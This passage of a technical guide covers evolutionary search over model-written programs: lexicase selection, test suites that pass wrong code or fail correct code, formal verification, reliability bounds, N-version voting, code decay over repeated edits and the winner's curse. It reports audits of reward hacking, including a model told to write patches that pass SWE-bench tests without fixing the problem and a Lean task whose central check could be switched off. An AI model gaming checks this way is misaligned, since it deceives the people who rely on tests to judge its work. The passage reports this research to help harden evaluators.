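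3. If one program is left, it becomes the parent. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the next test.
4. If the tests run out, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

Suppose three schedulers each face four kinds of day, and pass if every job starts before its deadline:

| Program | Ordinary day | Many small jobs | Evening rush | Memory-heavy jobs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
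| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

If the memory-heavy day comes first, only C passes, and it becomes the parent. Another possible order is the ordinary day, the memory-heavy day, the day of small jobs and the evening rush. C drops out on the ordinary day. A and B both fail the memory-heavy day, so they tie and both stay. Both pass the day of small jobs, and B drops out on the evening rush, leaving A as the parent. A wins under every order that doesn't begin with the memory-heavy day. That day comes first in a quarter of the orders, so A has a 75% chance of selection, C 25% and B none.

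A ranking by total would put B ahead of C. FunSearch's formula, applied to the averages 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 with a temperature of 0.1, would give A, B and C about a 92%, 7.5% and 0.6% chance of being selected. Lexicase makes better use of these programs because B passes nothing that A fails, while C contains the only working treatment of memory-heavy jobs, which a later program could combine with the rest of A. *Particularity* (2023) calls programs like C specialists and notes that they may be atrocious on most tests.

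With numerical scores, exact ties are rare, so the first test would usually decide the selection alone. Epsilon-lexicase, one of the variants that *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) lists, therefore also keeps programs that score close to the best. Another variant, down-sampled lexicase, uses only some of the tests for each selection, which can avoid running the rest. Lexicase selection is slower than selecting by a single total score, because choosing one parent may require checking every program's result on every test. But according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023), running the programs usually takes more computation than selecting among them.

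In genetic programming, lexicase has often solved more problems than tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the best total score. There is less evidence for programs written by language models. Pinna and colleagues used down-sampled lexicase, but combined it with their new fitness function. GEPA, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, also chooses parents by their results on individual cases, and it did best on only some of the problems.

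Lexicase also gives each test a lot of influence. If the memory-heavy test in the example were faulty, a quarter of all selections would go to a program whose only merit was passing it.

### Wrong programs that pass

A test suite can make two errors. It can pass a wrong program, which is a *false accept*, or fail a correct one, a *false reject*. How much a pass is worth depends on both rates, and on how many candidates were correct to begin with. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the share of correct ones that pass and *b* the share of wrong ones that pass. Then

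P(correct, given a pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of 1,000 candidates are correct, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so a passing program is correct with probability 100/145, or 0.69. On a harder task where only 1% are correct, the same suite passes 10 correct programs and about 50 wrong ones, and the probability falls to 0.17. For the probability to reach 0.95 on the harder task, the suite could pass only about one in 1,900 wrong programs.

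If a wrong program passes the tests and becomes a parent, its children tend to inherit both the fault and the ability to pass, so the 5% that applied to the first candidates will be too low for later ones.

Popular test suites let wrong programs through. HumanEval, an early benchmark for code-writing models, had only a few tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates additional test inputs automatically. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that this made the test suite 81 times larger. The new tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the old ones had passed. Most of the new tests were redundant, since a version of the enlarged suite 47 times smaller was about as effective. Professional suites also have gaps. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 programs that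 the contest site AtCoder had accepted and found confirmed bugs in some.

Larger tasks are harder to test. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench give a model a problem report from a public software project and check its *patch* (a change to the code) with tests that came with the human programmer's fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass these tests without solving the problem, then compared how each passing patch and the human fix behaved on the same inputs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that engineers had screened. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the human fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%.

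A different patch may still be correct, because a problem can have several good solutions. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw the tests and part of the human fix. Without that part of the fix, the 57.8% fell to 32.0%. These figures measure the share of tasks whose tests have a gap that a determined attacker can find, not *b* in the formula, which is the share of wrong programs that pass.

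Two other measurements are closer to what a search would encounter, because they start from patches that models wrote in honest attempts at the task. Rajan checked 873 passing patches from a coding model's training data, excluding those identical to the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the problem report described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how its verdicts are combined with a second model's, and no person checked the labels.

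Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate of wrong patches in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a small model, 26.1% were wrong, each confirmed by a script that exposed broken behaviour, and another 37.3% were undetermined. Between 37% and 74% of the passing patches were therefore correct, a range that includes the 0.69 of the worked example. Part of the gap between the two audits is probably due to the weaker model, which writes fewer correct patches. The audits also used different tasks and rules for calling a patch wrong.

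### Measuring and repairing a test suite

Designers can estimate how many faults a test suite misses before they use it in a search. A common measure is *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking its result. *Mutation testing* plants small faults in a correct program, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal", and counts how many the tests detect. (It is unrelated to the mutation operator that writes candidates.) *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark whose designers audited its tests, uses mutation testing because coverage is only weakly related to a suite's effectiveness, whereas detecting planted faults is related to detecting real ones.

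The same approach works for a checker that grades outputs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) altered outputs, some in ways that should change the checker's decision and some in ways that should not, and recorded what it decided. After calibration, the checker made no mistakes on one suite. In a separate audit after its designers froze it, it disagreed with the expected answer in 9 of 1,200 cases. That rate is low, but it applies to faults that someone thought to plant, and evolved programs may have other kinds.

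Tests added to block wrong patches can themselves be wrong. Rajan had a language model write such tests, and of the 105 with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected the human fix. Running each new test on a program known to be correct easily catches this mistake. The check misses tests that accept only that program, and it doesn't show whether a test rejects any wrong patches.

Stricter tests can make the original suite look worse than it is. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed additional ones. As the researchers refined their written criteria, the share they classed as truly wrong fell from 69% to 48%. Other failures came from faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or limits on computing resources.

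### Correct programs that fail

False rejects are harder to notice because the search discards the correct programs that the tests rejected. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For one of these tasks, the description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

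The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The flaws included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little and so passed incomplete fixes. This last flaw was the main one in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

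Such benchmarks take a lot of work to repair. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan's attacks still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 tasks.

False rejects were even more common in SWE-Gym, where Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. In the sample they used for training, such tests affected 74% of the tasks that their small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. They repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. One added sentence raised the model's success on a task from zero to seven of eight attempts. When a search makes no progress, the cause may therefore be a broken test rather than a hard problem, so the designers should read the failing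 test before buying more computing time.

The effect on selection depends on which correct programs fail. A test that fails every program doesn't change their ranking, but one that fails only some correct programs favours those that happen to match an arbitrary detail, and later generations will copy that detail. False rejects also make a pass less informative. If half of the correct programs fail, the probabilities of 0.69 and 0.17 drop to 0.53 and 0.09.

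### Proof as a fitness function

Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. *Formal verification* proves that the program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do, on every input. If the proof checker is sound, *b* in the formula becomes zero, and a program that passes is correct with probability 1, though only in the sense that it meets the specification, even if just one candidate in a million does.

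CryptOpt, which Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues presented in 2023, combines such proofs with evolutionary search. It works on the arithmetic behind encrypted web connections, where a rare error can become a security hole. An earlier tool, Fiat Cryptography, turns a mathematical description of this arithmetic into code with a machine-checked proof that the code computes the right function. All major browsers use it for parts of their security software. But when ordinary compilers translated this code into processor instructions, the result was much slower than the best hand-written versions. CryptOpt looks for a faster translation:

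1. It makes a small random change to the instructions, such as reordering them, of a kind that should leave the results the same.
2. It times the new version on the actual processor and keeps the fastest version so far.
3. A separate checker receives the winner and the original code, and tries to prove that both compute the same function.

Because of the proof, nobody has to trust the search, since a faulty change would fail in step 3. Nobody has to trust the ordinary compiler either, because CryptOpt bypasses it, and the checker itself has a machine-checked proof. Speed is still measured rather than proved, but a measurement error can only make the code slower than expected. A yes-or-no proof result can't guide the search, so CryptOpt uses running time for that and accepts only code that passes the proof.

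A language model could write the changes instead. Its mistakes might reduce efficiency but would not affect correctness. No checker can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. CryptOpt's checker works because its designers built it together with the search, and it can verify every kind of change the search makes. A model might restructure the code in a correct way that the checker can't verify, and the search would then lose a good program.

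The software around a proof can also fail. Rajan found a benchmark task in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, where a candidate could switch off the central check and have an invalid proof accepted.

A wrong or incomplete specification is harder to guard against, because the proof will still be valid. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it and is very fast, so a search that rewards speed will probably find something like it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even a complete description of the output leaves out how the program produces it. Encryption code can always return the right answer and still leak the secret key if its running time depends on the key.

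Cryptographic arithmetic suits this method because mathematicians have defined exactly what it should compute. A scheduler has no such exact definition. Google's engineers could prove that their function never divides by zero, but to prove that no job waits too long, they would first have to agree on how long a large job may fairly wait.

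## Estimating how reliable a program is

A program can earn a high fitness score and still fail often. Suppose one scheduler keeps 81% of a cluster busy every day, while another keeps 85% busy for nineteen days and 5% on the twentieth. Both average 81%, so a search that ranks by the average scores them equally, even though the second leaves the cluster almost idle about every three weeks.

Estimating reliability starts with a pass-or-fail rule for each input, such as the scheduler's deadline rule for each day. Running the tests then gives a record, such as 194 passes in 200. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests as well as the pass rate.

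### Ranking by a lower bound

Let *r* be a program's reliability, *n* the number of tests and *k* the number it passed. If the tests are independent random draws from the program's intended use, the probability of exactly *k* passes follows the binomial formula:

P(*k* passes) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] · *r*^*k* · (1 − *r*)^(*n*−*k*)

Working backwards from the record to *r* requires a starting belief, called a prior. The uniform prior treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Combining it with the record gives an updated belief, the posterior, which here is a Beta distribution:

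*r* ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), with mean (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The 95% lower bound is the value that *r* exceeds with probability 0.95. Spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute it, and for a record with no failures it is 0.05^(1/(*n*+1)).

| Record | Raw pass rate | Posterior mean | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 194 of 200 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
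| 200 of 200 | 100% | 0.995 | 0.985 |

The raw pass rate ranks the program with 9 of 9 above the one with 194 of 200, and the lower bound reverses the order. The reversal makes sense because even a mediocre program, with a reliability of 0.75, has a 7.5% chance of passing nine times in a row.

The prior matters most when the record is short. If most programs in a library have been about 95% reliable, an engineer might start from Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. The lower bound for 9 of 9 then rises from 0.74 to 0.90, while the bound for 194 of 200 hardly changes. Such a prior is reasonable if the new program resembles the old ones, but it raises a bad program's estimate because other programs did well.

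A lower bound is a cautious way to choose which program to use, but in a search it can hold back new programs. A new program would need about 50 passes in a row to overtake the program that passed 194 of 200 tests, so a promising program with a short record should get more tests before the comparison. The bound is also calculated separately for each program, so it doesn't correct for the luck in having the best record of many.

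### Records without failures

The rule of three approximates an upper bound on the failure probability of a program that has passed every test. A program that fails with probability *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, so after passing 200 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

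*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that shows how reliable programs with such a record are. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests. The worst program failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%, which is within the 1.5% that the rule allows. A program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 tests, so it is not surprising that one of the 27 did. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. The bound therefore held for every program, but it was far above the actual failure rate of most of them.

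A best guess at the failure rate is lower than an upper bound. With a uniform prior, the average estimate after *n* tests without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.5% after 200. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived more general formulas for this situation. The formulas combine random test results with earlier beliefs about the software and information about which inputs it will receive, and they don't require all inputs to be equally likely.

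None of these formulas can make a short test prove very high reliability. If *p* is the chance of failure on one input, the chance of at least one failure in *N* inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a helper function fails once in a million calls and other programs call it a million times a day, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day. Showing that its failure rate is that low would take about three million tests without a failure.

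Testing would take too long to establish the reliability required of software that controls aircraft or reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of a system that just meets it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Testing is faster for a program that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly. If the program gets one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure when testing one copy is 16 days. Many evolved programs are closer to this case, because a simulator can replay months of work in minutes. But every test also needs a correct answer to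 compare with, and producing that answer may take longer than running the program.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The binomial calculation assumes that each test adds new information. Tests that probe the same behaviour add little, because a program that passes one will usually pass the others. If the tests come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly

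*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 200 tests consist of 20 kinds of day with ten variations each. If the ten results always agree, ρ is 1 and the suite provides only as much information as 20 independent tests. The lower bound on reliability for a program that passes every test then falls from 0.985 to 0.87. If ρ is 0.5, the suite is equivalent to about 36 independent tests and the bound is 0.92. The enlarged version of HumanEval had a lot of this overlap between tests.

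The tests may also differ from real use. Suppose the 194 passes came from 180 of 180 ordinary days and 14 of 20 days with memory-heavy jobs. If memory-heavy days make up half of real use, the estimate should be 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85, well below the lower bound of 0.94. This reweighting is easy when somebody knows how often each kind of input occurs, but it can't help with kinds of input that the tests leave out.

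The unit used to measure a failure rate can also be misleading. In the missile experiment, every test was an unusual radar event. Knight and Leveson estimate that if such events occurred every ten minutes, a million tests would correspond to about 20 years of operation. A program that runs once a second would then handle 599 routine inputs for each unusual one. If it handled the routine inputs correctly, its failure rate per input would be far lower in operation than in the tests.

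Some programs give different results on the same input, for example because they use random numbers or call a language model. One of the students' programs did so by accident because its author forgot to set a function's result on one path. On that path the function returned whatever was in memory, which was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others. The program passed its 200 tests and later failed 607 times in the million.

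For programs like this, repeating a test isn't the same as adding one. If the evaluator runs *m* inputs *k* times each, the variance of the estimated reliability is

σ_b²/*m* + σ_w²/(*mk*)

where σ_b² measures how much the success rate differs between inputs and σ_w² how much results differ between runs on one input. More repeats shrink only the second term. With 200 executions to spend, running 200 different inputs once each gives a better estimate of overall reliability than running 20 inputs ten times. Repeats are still useful for finding out what kind of unreliability a program has. One that always fails on half of its inputs and one that fails half the time on every input both have a reliability of 0.5, but only the second can recover by trying again.

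All these estimates are of the probability that a program passes the evaluator. If the evaluator accepts some wrong answers, the program's true reliability is lower, and more tests with the same evaluator will not reveal the difference.

### Programs that depend on each other

Suppose an overnight job calls five library programs in turn and needs a correct result from each. If each program has a reliability of 0.98 and they fail independently, the job has a reliability of 0.98^5 = 0.90, so it fails one night in ten. To raise the job's reliability to 0.98, each program would have to reach 0.996. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 750 tests of each program without a failure.

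Assuming independence carries little risk in this case, because the job's reliability would still be 0.90 if the five programs never failed on the same night, and 0.98 if they always failed together. The greater risk is that a program's 0.98 comes from inputs unlike those that the other programs send it. For example, a forecasting program may work well on measured data but badly on the rounded figures that another program produces. Only tests of the whole job can reveal this.

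Independence matters much more when programs serve as backups for each other. In *N-version programming*, several programs do the same task and the majority's answer is used. If three programs fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail at once is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at 0.02, this is 0.12%. If the three programs fail on the same inputs, the probability is 2%, about 17 times higher.

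Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test this assumption, and the results clearly contradicted it. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, while independence would predict about 126, given each program's failure rate. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The students had worked separately, but about half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs had to use. Knight and Leveson don't think that unclear instructions caused the shared faults. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment at another institute exposed ambiguities in it.

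Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 made no mistakes in the next million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Each language had 419 inputs on which two or more of its programs failed, and these inputs were almost all the same across languages. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is often smaller.

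Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They regard this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. The share with no failures improved less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting protected well against an isolated bad program but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

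Most searches use one or two models, so the programs are likely to have more in common than in that experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from the same model with programs from different ones. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages. After discarding those that failed any of three basic tests, the researchers formed groups of three and five and took a majority vote on every remaining test. A program or group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed all the tests. They then calculated

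effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would if failures were independent. For groups of five, the value was 0.44 overall, and average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. When all five programs came from one model, the value fell to 0.24. These same-model groups were still more reliable, at 0.94, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. Five programs from a good model may therefore be more reliable than a mixture of good and bad ones, even though their mistakes are more alike.

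Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, where a backup would be most useful. Some overlap is inevitable because some tests are harder than others, which the independence calculation does not account for. The cause of the overlap makes little difference to a user, because the backup still fails when the main program does. Most of the twelve models were small or old by late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

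Programs in an evolving population are written by the same model and share ancestors, so two of them giving the same answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### How much of a parent's record a child inherits

A rewritten program starts with no test results, and running 200 tests on every child would take a lot of compute in a search with thousands of candidates. The parent's tests may seem worth counting too, since parent and child may share most of their code.

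Engineers have tried something similar since the 1970s with *reliability growth models*, which predict the reliability of the latest version of a program from the failures of earlier ones. Butler and Finelli fit such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six versions as its programmers removed bugs. The model predicted about 0.00006 for the next version, a twelvefold improvement, even though each of the last three repairs had reduced the failure rate by less than half. Its fitted value for the sixth version was already too optimistic by a factor of three. Growth models also rely on the program generally getting better, but a language model's rewrite can add new faults.

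A more cautious method is to count the parent's results at a discount. Suppose the parent passed 194 of 200 tests and the child has passed 20 of 20. With a weight of 0.1, the parent's record counts as 19.4 passes and 0.6 failures. Adding the child's results and the uniform prior gives

*r* ~ Beta(1 + 19.4 + 20, 1 + 0.6 + 0) = Beta(40.4, 1.6), with mean 40.4/42 = 0.96

The child's tests alone would give a mean of 0.95 and a lower bound of 0.87. Adding the discounted record raises the lower bound to about 0.90.

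The weight of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a badly chosen weight can make the estimate misleading. If the rewrite broke something and the child passed only 10 of 20 tests, its own record would give a mean of 0.50. Adding the parent's record with a weight of 0.1 would raise the mean to 0.72, and counting that record in full would raise it to 0.92, so a program that fails half its tests would look nearly as good as its parent.

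Engineers can choose the weight that would have best predicted the results of past rewrites whose children later received many tests of their own. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both the share of cases that a change improves and the share that it makes worse, called the regression rate. The pass rate alone can hide regressions. If a rewrite fixes ten cases and breaks eight, the pass rate rises slightly even though the child behaves differently from its parent in 18 cases.

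A single weight also fits poorly if most rewrites preserve the old behaviour and a few break it. An alternative is to estimate the chance that a rewrite causes a serious regression, say 20%, and update it with the child's test results. If an intact child is as reliable as its parent and a broken one could have any reliability, then 20 passes out of 20 lower the chance of a regression to about 2%. With only 10 passes out of 20, that chance rises to almost 100%, and the parent's record has almost no effect on the estimate. This method gives sensible estimates for both children in the example, but the initial 20% also has to come from observed regressions.

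The size of the edit should matter too. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that language models often change more code than a repair requires. Adding an instruction to preserve the existing code reduced the excess in all 50 settings tested and raised the share of correct repairs in 40 of them. For a group of smaller open-weight models, that share rose from 0.788 to 0.828. A parent's record is better evidence of a child's reliability when the child has fewer unnecessary changes, although a one-character edit can still break a program.

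### Whether code gets worse over repeated edits

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured what happens when models edit the same code repeatedly. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), models wrote short programs and then revised them in response to follow-up requests like those developers make. On average, the share of correct programs fell from 0.822 to 0.539 on one benchmark and from 0.746 to 0.438 on another. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-5 Nano lost 19% of its initial correctness, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B lost 69%.

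Larger projects show the same problem. *SWE-CI* (2026) had 20 models maintain existing codebases over many rounds and counted regressions, meaning changes that made a previously passing test fail. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without a regression, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half without one. For most models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, but for 11 of the 20, each regression tended to affect a smaller part of the test suite over time.

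These figures are a reason to avoid a high inheritance weight, but the weight can't be calculated directly from them. An agent that finishes a long project with one regression may have made dozens of harmless edits, and a minor regression counts the same as a severe one.

Code can also become harder to work with while it still passes its tests. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems that grow in stages. An agent might first write a tool that searches Python files, then add support for two more languages, then add a new kind of search. It builds each stage on its own earlier code and never sees the tests. A stage counts as solved only if the program also passes all the tests from previous stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model solved every stage of any problem.

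The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. They give each function *f* a mass,

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

where *CC* is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with each "if" and each loop. *Erosion* is the share of the total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10. They also measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and verbosity in 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding near-identical branches for each new option.

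For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took up to 30 past changes from each of 473 public Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects, and it rose more slowly, by about 0.005 per change compared with 0.026 per stage for the agents. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because each stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while many changes in a mature project touch only a few lines. Erosion also averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, twice the average for the public projects, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Among the public projects, size and popularity made little difference to erosion.

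Prompts that asked for clean code lowered erosion from the start, but in most cases it still rose from stage to stage. With a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. So cleaner code did not lead to more correct programs in this experiment, at least over the three to eight stages in each problem.

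*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) addresses that question more directly by comparing agents that build on earlier agents' code with agents that build on human developers' code. At most 24% of the projects that agents built up themselves stayed fully correct through three successive changes, equivalent to a success rate of about 62% per change. The failures included both failing at the new task and breaking old behaviour. But whenever the earlier tests still passed, agent-written code was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The paper concludes that protecting old tests matters more than reviewing code for style. This is encouraging for evolutionary search, whose evaluator can rerun every old test on every child. However, a long lineage may go through hundreds of changes, and complexity could take more than three to cause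 trouble.

Old tests offer less protection against security flaws, because a program can have a serious flaw and still give the right answer to every ordinary input. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten short C and Java programs that had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, which gave 400 versions. Analysis tools and human reviewers then looked for flaws. The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first rewrite and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds, presumably from the first rewrite, since the originals had none.

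The number of vulnerabilities depended heavily on the instruction. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one series that aimed for speed, the first rewrite of a memory-handling function removed the checks that kept it within its allotted space. An evaluator that rewards speed and never tests those checks would favour that change. Versions that had grown more complex also tended to have more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.64, although new features could account for both. These figures are rough because they come from only ten starting programs and one model, which is now long out of date. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) also found that code became less secure over repeated rewrites with all three models it tested, including GPT-5 Nano.

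Shukla and colleagues passed every rewrite on to the next round, good or bad, which is the main difference from evolutionary search. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) kept a rewrite only if it did better in automatic code checks. Within ten rounds, the amount of insecure code fell by up to 32%. So repeated editing doesn't have to make code less secure if the selection rule includes security.

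Selection can only act on flaws the evaluator detects. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* reports a deterioration rate of 4.2% to 10.5% when measured by code-checking tools, but a loss of reliability above 40% for both GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3 when a language model reviewed the code. The two methods measure different things, and the reviewing model may have raised false alarms. Even so, a search that selects programs using only the tools' results could reduce the number of flaws the tools detect while other flaws accumulate.

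## Correcting scores for repeated selection

If ten equally good programs are run on the same noisy test, the highest score overstates how good that program is. This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. An evolutionary search has this bias in every generation, because it keeps the candidate with the best score and then compares later candidates with that inflated score.

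Two quantities measure the bias. A program's *inflation* is its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set. The *overstatement* of a gain is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set. Suppose a starting program scores 50% on the selection set and 46% on the held-out set, and the final program scores 75% and 61%. The final program's inflation is 14 points. The gain is 25 points on the selection set and 15 on the held-out set, so the overstatement is 10 points. The overstatement is smaller than the final program's inflation because the starting program's score was already inflated by 4 points.

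### A formula for the winner's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large the bias is for a search with one incumbent. In each generation, a model writes *K* candidates from the incumbent, and all of them run on the same selection set. The measured gain of candidate *k* over the incumbent has three parts:

measured gain = *t*ₖ + *c* + *u*ₖ

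Here *t*ₖ is the candidate's true gain. The error *c* comes from the incumbent's own luck on these items, so it is the same for every candidate. The last part, *u*ₖ, is the candidate's own luck. Hu and Tang assume that the true gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* (the true spread), that the candidates' luck follows one with mean zero and standard deviation *e* (the noise), and that all the parts are independent. The formula then takes four steps:

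1. The shared error *c* moves all the candidates together, so it has no effect on which one wins. Apart from that error, their measured gains have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²).
2. The highest of *K* draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean. The value of κ depends only on *K*. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 3.2 for 1,000. The winner therefore appears to be σκ above its generation's mean.
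3. Only a share *h*² = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the variance between candidates is real. With normal distributions, the same share of a candidate's measured lead is real on average, so the winner's true lead is *h*²σκ.
4. The rest of the lead is luck:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) · σ · κ

On fresh items, *c* averages zero, so this is also the average overstatement of the winner's gain over the incumbent. Step 3 is a version of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

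Take four candidates with a true spread of 2 points:

| Noise *e* | σ | *h*² | Apparent lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6.3 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 points | 2.5 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

With noise of 6 points, the winner scores 6.5 points above its generation's mean but is really only 0.65 points better. Cutting the noise to 1.5 points shrinks the apparent lead and increases the real one, because better candidates are then more likely to win. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so this cut takes 16 times as many items, for example 256 instead of 16. Writing more candidates helps much less. With noise of 6 points and 16 candidates, the apparent lead rises to 11.2 points and the real one to only 1.1.

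A candidate that beats its generation's mean may still be worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent, the winner in the first row appears 4.5 points better than the incumbent but is really 1.35 points worse.

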